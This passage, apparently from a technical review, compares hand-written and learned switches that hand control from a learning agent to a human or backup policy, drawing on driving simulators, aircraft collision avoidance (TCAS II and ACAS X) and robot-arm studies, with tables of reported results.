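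In the other tests, the agent learned at the same time. In one, it earned 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 5 points per step. The shortest route led through a zone where each position carried a 50% chance of losing 100 points. The guarded agent learned the shortest safe route, worth 70 points, while the rival methods went through the zone. It also had the lowest safety costs in a lunar-landing game and on a grid with dangerous squares. Each rival trained a single policy, and none had a guardian with a hand-written switch, so these results do not show whether a learned switch was better than a hand-written one.

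Penalizing interventions does not prevent repeated handovers. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network trained on 111,800 simulated drives estimates the speed and collision risk of the agent and the backup policy, and the switch uses these estimates to decide on a takeover. Before returning control, the switch searches through possible changes in the weather, traffic and sensors over the next three stretches of road, with a penalty for repeated switching. A hand-written rule also forbids returning control at junctions, at roundabouts or during lane changes.

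They compared this planned return of control with a version that never returned it and one that returned it whenever the next step looked better. The version that never returned control was the safest, but the planned version was nearly as safe and usually faster. When cameras failed temporarily, the version that looked only one step ahead failed to complete the route much more often. These results support planning before returning control, but they don't show how learned switches compare with hand-written ones, because all three versions used learned estimates.

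### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest comparison between hand-written and optimised logic comes from commercial aviation. TCAS II warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off if a collision is likely. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has required it since December 1993 on airliners with more than 30 seats. Pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS II's decision about when to issue an instruction corresponds to the switch.

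TCAS II uses hand-written rules based on the time until two aircraft are closest. According to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the threshold rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, with further limits on the expected distance between the aircraft. Many more rules handle inaccurate measurements and unexpected manoeuvres. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* that one recent version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

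ACAS X, the intended successor, replaces most of these rules with a table calculated by computer. Engineers assign a penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to each type of instruction, to reversing an instruction and to strengthening one. They also supply a model of how likely different aircraft movements and pilot responses are. The computer then works backward through time, calculating the expected penalty of each instruction in each state using the penalties it has already found for the states that may follow. In flight, the system looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty once a second.

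This calculation, called dynamic programming, solves the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning but uses a known model instead of trial and error. The penalty for an instruction has the same purpose as α in the parachute example.

Holland and colleagues compared the two systems in millions of encounters generated from a model based on nine months of US radar data. A near collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table shows how many near collisions remain for every 1,000 that would happen without either system:

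| System | All near collisions | Also happened without the system | Caused by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 36 | 19 | 16 |
| ACAS X | 15 | 7 | 8 |

ACAS X reduced the total by 59%. It also halved the number of near collisions caused by instructions, such as telling an aircraft to climb into another's path. A false alarm can therefore create danger as well as interrupt the task.

ACAS X and TCAS II were compared on the same encounters, with the same kind of transponder data and the same model of pilots' reactions. Better sensors do not explain the difference between them, whereas the drone's switch had extra inputs that could explain its advantage. But ACAS X made better use of the data, because it considers many possible positions and speeds for each aircraft, while TCAS II uses a single estimate.

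To test for false alarms, Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. More than 80% of TCAS II's instructions in such areas occur during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft pass each other as planned with 500 feet of vertical separation. ACAS X gave 50% or 59% fewer instructions overall than TCAS II (the paper reports both figures), and 28% fewer disruptive instructions to climb or descend.

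These results took fifteen months and nine versions of the table. The first three versions issued fewer instructions than TCAS II, but more disruptive ones. Engineers then raised the general penalty for issuing an instruction and added a penalty for instructions that differ greatly from the aircraft's current climb or descent. The optimisation removed the need to write each rule by hand, but people still had to examine the system's behaviour and adjust the penalties until that behaviour was acceptable to pilots.

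Later tests found a smaller safety benefit. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites a recent validation in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II if all pilots followed their instructions, and 47% safer if one of the two crews did not. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer instructions overall, but did worse than TCAS II in some areas.

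The Dutch study's own simulations, which included random sensor errors and variation in pilots' reactions, showed that the usual methods often underestimate the probability of a near collision. They do so more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, so they may exaggerate the advantage of ACAS Xa. Whether pilots responded made a much larger difference than the choice of system, so a better switch can do little if pilots don't carry out the manoeuvre. In US data on 80,955 encounters, excluding approaches to parallel runways, pilots followed only about 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend.

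The 2023 study still describes TCAS II as the system required on commercial aircraft. A year after the mid-air collision over the Potomac in Washington, FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that a law then awaiting enactment would press the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for widespread use of ACAS X.

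## Switches learned from human interventions and from uncertainty

When a person supervises a learning agent, each takeover marks a moment when they judged its driving unsafe, so a record of takeovers can be used to train an automatic switch. If several networks trained for the same task disagree about what to do, the agent may be about to make a mistake, so a switch can also use their disagreement as a signal.

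The main purpose of these switches is to save human effort, because a person who has to be ready to take over can do nothing else. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the choice between human takeovers, requests for help and expert labels as a trade-off between coverage, safety and the expert's effort.

### Three early methods

The early methods grew out of DAgger, an imitation learning method. An agent that only copies recordings of an expert eventually drifts into situations the recordings do not contain. In DAgger, the agent drives, the expert labels every state it reached with the right action, and the agent trains again on those labels. This takes a lot of the expert's time, and people find it hard to give the right steering angle when the car does not respond to them.

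Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the number of questions with SafeDAgger. They labelled a state unsafe if the squared difference between the agent's steering and a reference driver's exceeded a threshold. Once trained, a classifier predicted this label from the camera image without asking the reference driver, who took over whenever it predicted an unsafe state. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer questions than DAgger, and its agents drove more laps without a crash. But the labels ignored braking, so a state in which the agent steered correctly but failed to brake counted as safe.

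In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over and keeps control until they hand it back. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, trained the agent as a group of networks and measured its doubt by how much their outputs varied:

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands. They recorded the doubt at every human takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values, because later takeovers involved an agent closer to the finished one. In simulation, agents learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, and the researchers also trained the method on a real car with simulated obstacles.

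They used the threshold only to assess where the finished agent would drive well, and left using it as a live switch to future work. An average would be a lenient threshold for a live switch. If the recorded doubts were spread evenly around the average, the switch would have stayed off about half the times the person took over.

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) trains a network to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. The network scores each step, and a score below 0.5 means that the step does not look like the expert's. After β such steps in a row, the robot stops and asks a person whether it was about to fail. If so, the person takes over. If not, β rises by 1. If the person has to stop the robot without a warning, β falls by 3. β therefore settles where there are about three false alarms for every missed failure.

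Agents trained this way succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at three simulated robot-arm tasks after at most 50 minutes of running time. The score predicted failure better than the networks' uncertainty in some cases and worse in others, and triggering on either signal gave reasonable results throughout. But predictions were correct more than half the time only when β was 30 to 50, which means a delay of 3 to 5 seconds. A slow-moving robot arm can wait that long, but a car at 25 metres per second would travel at least 75 metres in that time.

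### Imitating the takeover rule

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism needs a supervisor for only the first two drives. After that, the switch calls the expert when necessary. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, base it on a value function Q(s, a) that should be high when an expert would take over. They train it toward three targets:

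- −1 for the expert's action in each state where the expert drove
- +1 for the agent's current action in the same state, if its squared difference from the expert's action exceeds ε
- γ times the highest value in the next state, for every recorded step

The last target spreads high values backward in time. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps before one with a value of 1 gets a value of about 0.90, so the switch can call the expert before the agent makes its mistake. The values also fall as the agent improves, because its current actions differ less from the expert's.

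The expert takes over when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in the agent's recorded states, so about 5% of those states always lie above the threshold. Takeovers can become rarer than that only if Q is lower in the agent's new states than in its old ones. Control returns to the agent when the squared difference between its action and the expert's is no more than ε, the average squared difference in the expert's data.

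The labels come from differences between the agent's and the person's actions, not from when people took over, so the method assumes that people take over whenever the agent's action differs enough from their own. Like the statistical switch, it can raise a false alarm when the agent's action is different but safe.

Cai and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive with a neural network in place of the human. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. If the expert had to watch, every step counted, and otherwise only the steps on which the expert drove. EnsembleDAgger triggers on disagreement among networks, and ThriftyDAgger on unfamiliar states or a high estimated risk of failure. Proxy Value Propagation relies on a supervisor and learns high values for the supervisor's actions and low ones for the actions they replaced. The agents drove alone in the test:

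| Method | Who or what triggers a takeover | Steps driven by the expert | All training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert always drives | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 ± 0.04 |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 ± 0.07 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Doubt | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Unfamiliarity or risk | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
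| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Learned value function | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

The new method almost matched the expert, which succeeded in 84% of episodes on its own. The comparison with EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger is strong evidence for the switch, because all three agents copied about the same number of expert actions in the same way, and the differences are more than four standard errors. The comparison with the two supervised methods is less direct, since their agents had less than half as many expert actions to learn from, but it does show that the same amount of supervisor attention achieves more when nobody has to watch the agent.

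In a simpler test on a road with traffic cones and a roadblock, the new switch called the expert only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps. After 4,000 steps it no longer called the expert at all, while ThriftyDAgger still did so near the obstacles. Removing the target that spreads values backward, which the switch uses to predict future takeovers, lowered the success rate in the main test from 0.82 to 0.57.

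The safety evidence is weaker because it measures agreement with the expert in situations likely to be dangerous, rather than collisions prevented. Cai and colleagues looked at states in which the expert would brake or turn sharply. In those states, their agent's actions came to match the expert's faster than did those of agents trained with the other two automatic switches.

The paper acknowledges that the method was not tested with people and that it assumes the expert acts correctly. The test also suited the method because, during the supervised drives, the neural network took over whenever the difference between the actions exceeded a limit, which is the rule that the labels assume. A person would follow that rule less exactly.

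### Learning from people's judgement of each takeover

People who are tired, distracted or new to a task may take over at the wrong time and then drive badly. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* therefore uses a switch, called a gating agent, to give a person control for a fixed number of steps. Afterwards, the person judges whether the takeover was necessary and whether this stretch of driving went better than the previous one.

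A reward model r learns from the second answer, using the same kind of formula as the comparison-based risk score for near-crashes. The switch's reward for a takeover is

I + λ · (sum of r over the stretch)

where I is the answer to the first question and λ sets the weight of the second. Reinforcement learning then estimates the long-term value of a takeover and of leaving the agent in control, and the switch chooses the higher one.

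The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for its other steps, so it learns to avoid situations in which the switch would intervene. Because it does not copy the human's driving, bad human driving cannot teach it bad habits directly.

Xue and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience of the simulator. They added random delays and changes of speed to imitate remote control. The comparison included a switch that imitates people's takeovers, a switch that triggers when the agent's estimated chance of success is low (BCVA), and RLIF, in which a person supervises and the agent is penalised for the step before each takeover. Every method in the table had 20,000 training steps:

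| Method | Steps needing human attention | Safety violations in training | Return in test | Violations per test episode | Success rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 38 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Imitation of takeovers | 9,400 | 66 | 71 | 1.9 | 0% |
| BCVA | 12,900 | 74 | 143 | 5.0 | 6% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 175 | 6.1 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 170 | 3.9 | 19% |
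| Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy | 7,900 | 51 | 264 | 5.8 | 40% |

The new method needed 60% less human attention than constant supervision, and its agents succeeded about twice as often as those of the next best method. It also had the fewest violations in training, although its small lead over EnsembleDAgger could be due to chance. In the test, its agents had more violations per episode than RLIF's, probably because they drove further. Both had a little over two violations per 100 points of return. The new method's agents still failed in 60% of episodes, so they are far from safe drivers.

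Participants rated the concentration it required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for Proxy Value Propagation and 4.7 for RLIF. They also reported less anxiety, at 2.0 compared with 3.5 and 4.3.

These methods also train their agents differently, so the table cannot show how much the switch contributed. A separate experiment on three simulated robots changed only the switch. Scores are averages over experts of three levels, and 100 is the score of a standard expert:

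| Switch | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on feedback | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| Imitating takeovers | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| Doubt | 81 | 18 | 22 |

The choice of switch made little difference on the simplest robot and a very large difference on Walker2d. But the researchers simulated the feedback by comparing true rewards and estimated values, which gave the feedback-trained switch accurate information about the task that the other two lacked. The method assumes accurate feedback, and real people's answers would be less reliable.

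### Switching on confidence

In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) first use human takeovers to train a policy to drive as the supervising person would. A copy of this policy then becomes the agent and learns from rewards, without supervision, to improve on the original, which is kept as a backup.

A network predicts the return from each policy's proposed action as a bell curve with mean Q and standard deviation σ. The confidence that the agent's action is better is

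P = Φ((Q_agent − Q_backup) / √(σ_agent² + σ_backup²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The agent acts only if P exceeds 0.85. Suppose the predicted returns are 52 for the agent's action and 50 for the backup policy's. If both standard deviations are 1, P is 0.92 and the agent acts. If both are 2, P is 0.76 and the backup policy acts. The switch therefore treats uncertainty as a reason for caution only when it is large compared with the expected gain.

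The full method reached its destination in 91% of MetaDrive test episodes and averaged 0.16 collisions per episode, compared with 81% and 0.90 for Proxy Value Propagation. Both used 15,000 steps of human driving, but the full method then trained for another 950,000 steps without a supervisor, so the improvement did not come from the switch alone. It had about 36 collisions in the 50,000 supervised steps and 140 in the unsupervised ones. The collision rate per step was about a fifth as high without the supervisor. The same kind of reinforcement learning without any human help had 7,440 collisions in a million steps.

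Removing parts of the method gives better evidence about the switch. When the agent began to learn from rewards, its performance dropped by 70% with no backup policy, 50% with a switch that compared only the average predictions, and 20% with the full confidence test. The full version also had the fewest collisions during training.

Li and colleagues also state a guarantee, but it cannot be correct at the setting they used. According to their theorem, the guarded car's return is at least the backup policy's return minus

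(1 − β) · √2 · σ_max · Φ⁻¹(δ) / (1 − γ)

where β is a weighted intervention rate between 0 and 1, σ_max is an upper limit on the standard deviations, and δ is 1 minus the required confidence. With δ = 0.15, Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −1.04, so subtracting this term raises the guaranteed return. Any larger number is also an upper limit on the standard deviations, so choosing a larger σ_max would raise the guarantee without limit.

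The researchers also trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University for 100,000 steps, at ten steps per second, with a person able to take control at any time. The vehicle then completed its training route and drove on a second one, where it passed a stationary car and handled a busy junction. The researchers do not report success rates, the number of takeovers or results for another method. The test therefore shows that a vehicle trained this way can drive in real traffic, but not how reliably or how much the switch helped.

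### Calling for advice when value estimates are uncertain

A value function's estimates can be uncertain because the agent has seen too little of a situation, or because the situation itself is unpredictable, such as a junction hidden by a parked lorry. More training reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, measure the two separately. They treat disagreement among several value estimates as a sign of inexperience, and a wide spread among the worst predicted outcomes of the agent's action as a sign that the situation is unpredictable.

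If either measure is high compared with its recent values, an expert takes control for five steps. The agent then has to drive for at least five steps before it can call the expert again. The threshold adjusts to recent values because the researchers cannot know in advance how large the uncertainty will be, and because the uncertainty changes as the agent learns. The expert is the CARLA simulator's rule-based driver, which has access to the position of every vehicle.

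They tested the method at junctions without traffic lights. The agent controlled only the speed, and it drove without the expert in the test. The figures are success rates:

| Training | Dense traffic | Maximum traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert advice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| One step of advice at a time, up to 50% of training | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Five steps at a time, up to 25% of training | 0.69 | 0.58 |
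| Five steps at a time, up to 50% of training | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Five steps at a time, up to 75% of training | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Expert advice helped only in moderate amounts and in stretches long enough to show a whole manoeuvre. Too much advice made the agent perform worse than one without an expert. The best gains were 5 to 7 percentage points, but they could be partly due to chance, since each method had only three training runs and the standard deviations were about 5 points.

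The five-step wait suits a teacher but not a safety guardian, because danger may return during the wait. For deployment, Abouelazm and colleagues tried a simpler switch that brakes the car to a stop when the spread of bad outcomes exceeds its 90th percentile on validation drives. This switch raised the success rate in dense traffic from 0.74 to 0.76. Running out of time also counts as a failure, so the needless stops apparently did not cancel the benefit.

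### Late, missing and inconsistent takeovers

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) trains a classifier on labels that are 1 while a person operates a robot and 0 otherwise. People need a second or more to react, so at ten steps per second, the last 10 or so steps before a takeover may already have been dangerous but are labeled 0. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would trigger as late as the person did.

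*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by also labelling the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. Its controller plans 15 steps ahead. The agent's earlier steps are treated as good enough. The agent learns a score that separates good steps from bad ones, which a switch also needs. On a one-tenth-scale model car, the method needed 311 steps of expert control to learn a turn without collisions, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger's agent, which learned only from the human's recoveries, steered about 60% more jerkily.

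Labelling a fixed number of steps before each takeover as unsafe can also mislabel harmless steps. If the label covers 15 steps but a pedestrian walks into the road only three steps before the takeover, the first 12 were harmless, and a switch trained on those labels learns to raise false alarms.

People also take over too early. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a supervisor cannot see what the agent is about to do and may interrupt a recovery. Xue and colleagues describe one drive in which the switch that imitated takeovers was likely to intervene at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near danger. People who are asked afterwards have time to think, but they still cannot see what would have happened without the takeover.

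Inconsistent supervision limits what an agent can learn. When Spencer and colleagues used an expert network that scored similar-looking situations very differently, agents trained with their method and with HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. In a different experiment, an expert who intervened too readily kept the agent from seeing its mistakes, while one who rarely intervened gave it too little to learn from.

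The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent drives too fast past parked vans, and one van in 1,000 hides a pedestrian whom the agent would hit. A supervisor who watches the agent pass 500 vans has a 61% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and the method of Spencer and colleagues would then label those steps as good enough.

Li and colleagues' upper bound on risk during supervised training accounts for unsafe actions that the person fails to stop. If the probability of such a miss is κ, the bound increases by κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a κ of 1% adds 1, as much as one certain failure. But a record of takeovers alone is not enough to estimate κ, because it omits the dangers the person missed.

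### Confident mistakes

A switch based on uncertainty needs no records of human takeovers, but it can miss real danger and can also trigger when there is none. Suppose five networks output steering values of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31 in a bend that needs 0.60. The variance is 0.00004, far below the threshold of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used for EnsembleDAgger in MetaDrive, so the agent keeps control and leaves the road. Suppose instead that two networks would pass a stationary car on the left, at −0.2, and three on the right, at 0.2. The variance is 0.038, which is above the threshold, so the expert takes over even though either side is safe.

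Both errors occurred in the experiments. Cai and colleagues show a drive in which the car ahead turned suddenly and the human expert judged that intervention was needed, but the networks' uncertainty stayed low. Later, high uncertainty triggered a request on a curve that the agent could already handle. Xue and colleagues add that uncertainty in a dangerous area can fall after a few visits because the networks' outputs come to agree there, whether or not the networks have learned to drive safely.

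The proposed remedies add information about what goes wrong. Ablett and colleagues train their predictor on the agent's own steps as well as the expert's, so it can recognise the agent's typical mistakes even when the agent is confident. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases the takeover on a reward model that tracks task progress. Abouelazm and colleagues add the predicted spread of bad outcomes, which can be wide at a blind junction even if all the value estimates agree. But this spread is also learned, so it can be too narrow for accidents of a kind absent from training.

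## Unfamiliar conditions and learned switches backed by fixed rules

A learned switch estimates danger from examples, so its estimates can go wrong when conditions differ from those in which engineers collected the examples. The surroundings may change, for instance with snow or different road markings, or a camera may get dirty. The agent may also change because engineers retrain it or give it a new task, and it may then make mistakes that the examples don't include.

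### Accuracy in changed conditions

*SEVI* hands over control when an action is too risky or too unfamiliar. The paper measured how much accuracy several safety critics lost when robot-arm tasks moved from familiar conditions to changed ones. In one task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. In another, a real arm had to plug in a USB connector, and the changes were extra objects and a different cable layout.

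Balanced accuracy averages the share of dangerous runs that the critic flags and the share of safe runs that it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Task and critic | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, changed | Dangerous runs flagged, familiar | Dangerous runs flagged, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, single risk estimate | 85% | 66% | 77% | 61% |
| Block, group of networks | 90% | 74% | 86% | 63% |
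| Block, SEVI | 93% | 80% | 92% | 73% |
| USB, single risk estimate | 70% | 58% | 58% | 51% |
| USB, group of networks | 79% | 64% | 82% | 43% |
| USB, SEVI | 84% | 74% | 82% | 57% |

Every critic lost between 10 and 19 percentage points. On the USB task, the group of networks flagged about half as many dangerous runs as before, but it also raised fewer false alarms (15% of safe runs, down from 25%). An engineer who monitored only false alarms would have thought the switch had improved.

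SEVI's critic outputs a risk estimate together with three numbers, ν, α and β, that describe how well the training data support it. Its uncertainty is

uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1))

where ν measures the amount of evidence. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 if ν is 5 and 1.0 if ν is 0.5. The threshold on the USB task was 0.45, so the backup policy would take over in the second case even if the predicted risk were low. While the agent was learning that task, this extra condition cut unsafe events from 32 to 15 per training session. But the critic still missed 43% of dangerous runs in changed conditions.

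Sensor noise can make a switch miss more errors and raise more false alarms. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its manoeuvres in words. The alarm compares the model's explanations for a clean and a noisy version of the same camera image. With severe noise, the share of driving errors it detected fell to 63.3%, and its false-alarm rate rose to 27.1%. The model's explanations still sounded coherent while its planned path went wrong. The alarm is only usable in research, because a car on the road has no clean copy of the image to compare.

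A change of road can have an even larger effect on false alarms. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, use a small language model that reads a text description of the traffic and labels what another vehicle is doing, such as passing or merging. The switch calculates

score = (1 − c) + d

where c is the model's confidence in its label and d, from 0 to 1, measures how badly the car's planned movement fits that label. If a running average of the score reaches 0.35, the switch blocks the manoeuvre and steers the plan back toward the middle of the lane.

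On city roads like those in its training data, the switch triggered needlessly twice in 5.9 minutes, or 0.34 times a minute. On unfamiliar highways, it triggered 60 times in 8 minutes, or 7.5 times a minute. The switch made ten decisions a second in the highway test and only two in the city test, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but drivers would not accept a takeover every eight seconds. In 44 of the 60 cases, the model had labelled another vehicle as blocking the way, with a median confidence of 0.84. A switch that rejects only low-confidence labels would not have caught these mistakes.

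### When the agent changes

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to an alarm when the agent changes. It used 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each task had its own trained version of the model, so a new task also meant a new agent.

The measure is the probability that a failed run gets a higher danger score than a successful run of the same task. It fell from 0.62 to 0.536 after the change, where 0.5 is chance. The alarms were already weak before the change, since each had learned from only ten runs.

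A new threshold can't repair this. If a failed run scores 0.3 and a successful one 0.6, any threshold low enough to catch the failure also flags the success. Jadhav and colleagues instead adjust the last layer of the alarm's network after every run. They choose the weights θ that minimise

sum over runs of (discount · (outcome − predicted outcome)²) + a · (distance of θ from the original weights)²

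where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and older runs count less. The second term keeps the alarm close to its original form until it has seen enough outcomes. This raised the measure from 0.536 to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for an alarm that started afresh at the moment of the change. In simulation, the gains were smaller, at 0.02 to 0.05 in four of five tests, with no clear difference in the fifth.

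The threshold moves separately, and only after successful runs. A false alarm raises it by 0.045, and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so it settles where about one successful run in ten causes a false alarm.

Training an alarm on failures suits a robot arm that can fail without serious harm, but a car can't be crashed repeatedly to collect training data. A guardian that takes over also prevents the outcome that the alarm would learn from.

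### How fixed rules fail

A fixed rule can fail in unfamiliar conditions even though it has no training data, because a measurement or assumption it relies on may stop being valid. In the earlier example, the safe following distance grew from 30 to 58 metres when poor grip reduced the car's braking. A rule that still assumes dry tyres would set the distance 28 metres too short, and an engineer can calculate this error before the car drives on ice.

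In *Gating Before Commitment*, the car detected lanes with a hand-written rule that looked for a yellow centre line. The unfamiliar highways had none, so the rule found the lane in only 4.5% of images. The learned switch therefore received bad descriptions, and a hand-written switch that needed the lane position would have too.

With good measurements, a simple rule can beat the learned score. Xu and Sankar tested a rule that triggers when a vehicle's motion crosses a lane, using 394 recorded conflicts and 1,863 harmless encounters. At a false-alarm rate of 9.3% for both methods, the rule detected 80% of the conflicts and the learned score detected 23%. The test favoured the rule because the researchers had defined a conflict partly by sideways movement, although the same definition also supplied the language model's training labels.

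*Dual Stress* (2026) tested computed alarms for a robot that plans its path with a model of motion, keeping the thresholds fixed under eleven changed conditions. Under every change to the robot and every mild change to its sensors, the stress alarm was the only one to warn of 23.4% to 27.5% of the collisions that braking could still have prevented. Two heavy sensor corruptions reduced this share to 19.8% and 17.0%. In those conditions, a second alarm caught 169 and 308 collisions that no other alarm caught, so having both became more useful.

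The researchers also reran 85 collisions that only the stress alarm had predicted, this time applying full brakes as soon as the alarm went off, and the robot avoided 82 of them. The researchers had not yet tried braking at other times, which might also have prevented some of these collisions.

A rule can also depend on a learned component. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied four neural networks that plan a car's path from its sensor data. Their fixed rule flags a plan if it comes within 1 metre of where the same network expects another road user to be. The learned monitor uses these predicted positions as well as the network's internal signals. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct when each method caught 30%, 50% or 70% of the collisions:

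| Planner | Rule, 30% caught | Learned, 30% caught | Rule, 50% caught | Learned, 50% caught | Rule, 70% caught | Learned, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57% | 93% | 58% | 63% | 19% | 37% |
| VAD | 72% | 63% | 28% | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| GenAD | 71% | 77% | 66% | 59% | 15% | 43% |
| SparseDrive | 77% | 78% | 73% | 54% | 15% | 37% |

The rule worked well for collisions the planner could predict. If the planner did not predict another road user near its path, the rule gave the plan a danger score of zero, whether or not a collision followed. Catching 70% of collisions therefore required flagging zero-scoring plans at random, many of them harmless.

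In a separate simulator full of dangerous situations, braking to a standstill whenever the learned monitor raised an alarm reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The comparison with the rule used new test scenes from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the learned monitor's advantage in that comparison is not evidence that it would work with a new sensor or in a new country.

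### Checking a switch before use

A certifier needs evidence that a switch behaves as specified in every permitted situation, and can get it for a simple switch. A distance rule changes its output at only one distance. A linear switch, such as the parachute switch with its weighted sum of nine inputs, is harder to check but still manageable. If each input has a permitted range, the sum is highest and lowest when every input is at one end of its range. The signs of the weights show which of the 2⁹, or 512, such combinations is the worst.

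A large network offers no such shortcut. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The network is a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive units. Two layers of 256 units have up to 2⁵¹² patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Checking them one by one is impossible, although many can never occur and verification software can rule out large groups together.

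*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes severe scaling problems in applying formal verification to large models. It is also hard to specify what such a model should do. An engineer can write a rule that a car must brake when the gap is below 30 metres, but cannot write one that identifies every camera image containing a pedestrian.

The paper therefore recommends proving properties of small components and stating each learned component's assumptions, such as a minimum sensor quality or a maximum delay. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of guessing. A simple switch could then give control to the backup policy.

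*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the data shifts after approval, engineers must update the description of permitted operating conditions and the safety documents based on it. An alarm that adjusts its weights after every run, like the one in the robot-arm study, would need a proof that covers all the weights it might learn.

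Even a complete check confirms only that a switch meets its specification. A certifier could prove that the 10-metre rule always triggers at 10 metres, but the car travelling at 25 metres per second would still crash.

### Learned warnings with fixed limits

One way to combine the two kinds of switch is to put a fixed filter after a learned alarm. *LSRE* (2025) uses a network to recognise dangerous situations in the CARLA driving simulator. In 30 minutes of normal driving, the network alone raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames. Adding a fixed rule that smooths out brief changes in the network's output reduced this to 0.98%. The drives contained no dangerous events, so this test did not measure how much the filter delays a justified alarm.

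A fixed limit can also shut down a learned guardian when conditions are too unfamiliar for it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a learned filter may act randomly or overconfidently in an unfamiliar state and make the danger worse. The system therefore stops the robot if the filter can't keep its uncertainty below a threshold. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, the filter first prevented an unsafe movement even though the blocks had unfamiliar colours. When its uncertainty later rose above the threshold, the robot stopped. Stopping works as a fallback for a robot arm at a table, but not for an aircraft in flight.

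In Xu and Sankar's system, the learned switch is a language model that can block a manoeuvre before the car commits to it. A fixed rule then rejects any plan that would leave the road corridor. They replayed a real accident in which a car drifted off a rural road after an oncoming pickup had passed. Although the learned switch was meant to give the early warning, it detected the problem after 0.23 seconds and the fixed rule after 0.10, both before the simulated car would have left the corridor at 0.40 seconds. Only the learned switch corrected the plan, because the fixed rule was set up to record its rejections in this experiment, not to act on them.

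The first version counted an "uncertain" label as half a conflict, which caused nine needless triggers in the 5.9 minutes of city driving. The later version treats the label as an abstention and can't intervene while the model is uncertain. SEVI instead hands over control when uncertainty is high. Both choices helped in their own tests, but abstaining is dangerous if no other check remains active, and frequent takeovers are tolerable only if the backup policy can act without doing harm.

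A guardian can also correct an action slightly before it takes over completely. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, use this order:

1. If a learned critic predicts low risk, the agent's action goes ahead.
2. If the risk is moderate, the guardian searches for a similar action with a lower predicted risk.
3. If the risk of a collision is high, a learned backup policy takes over.

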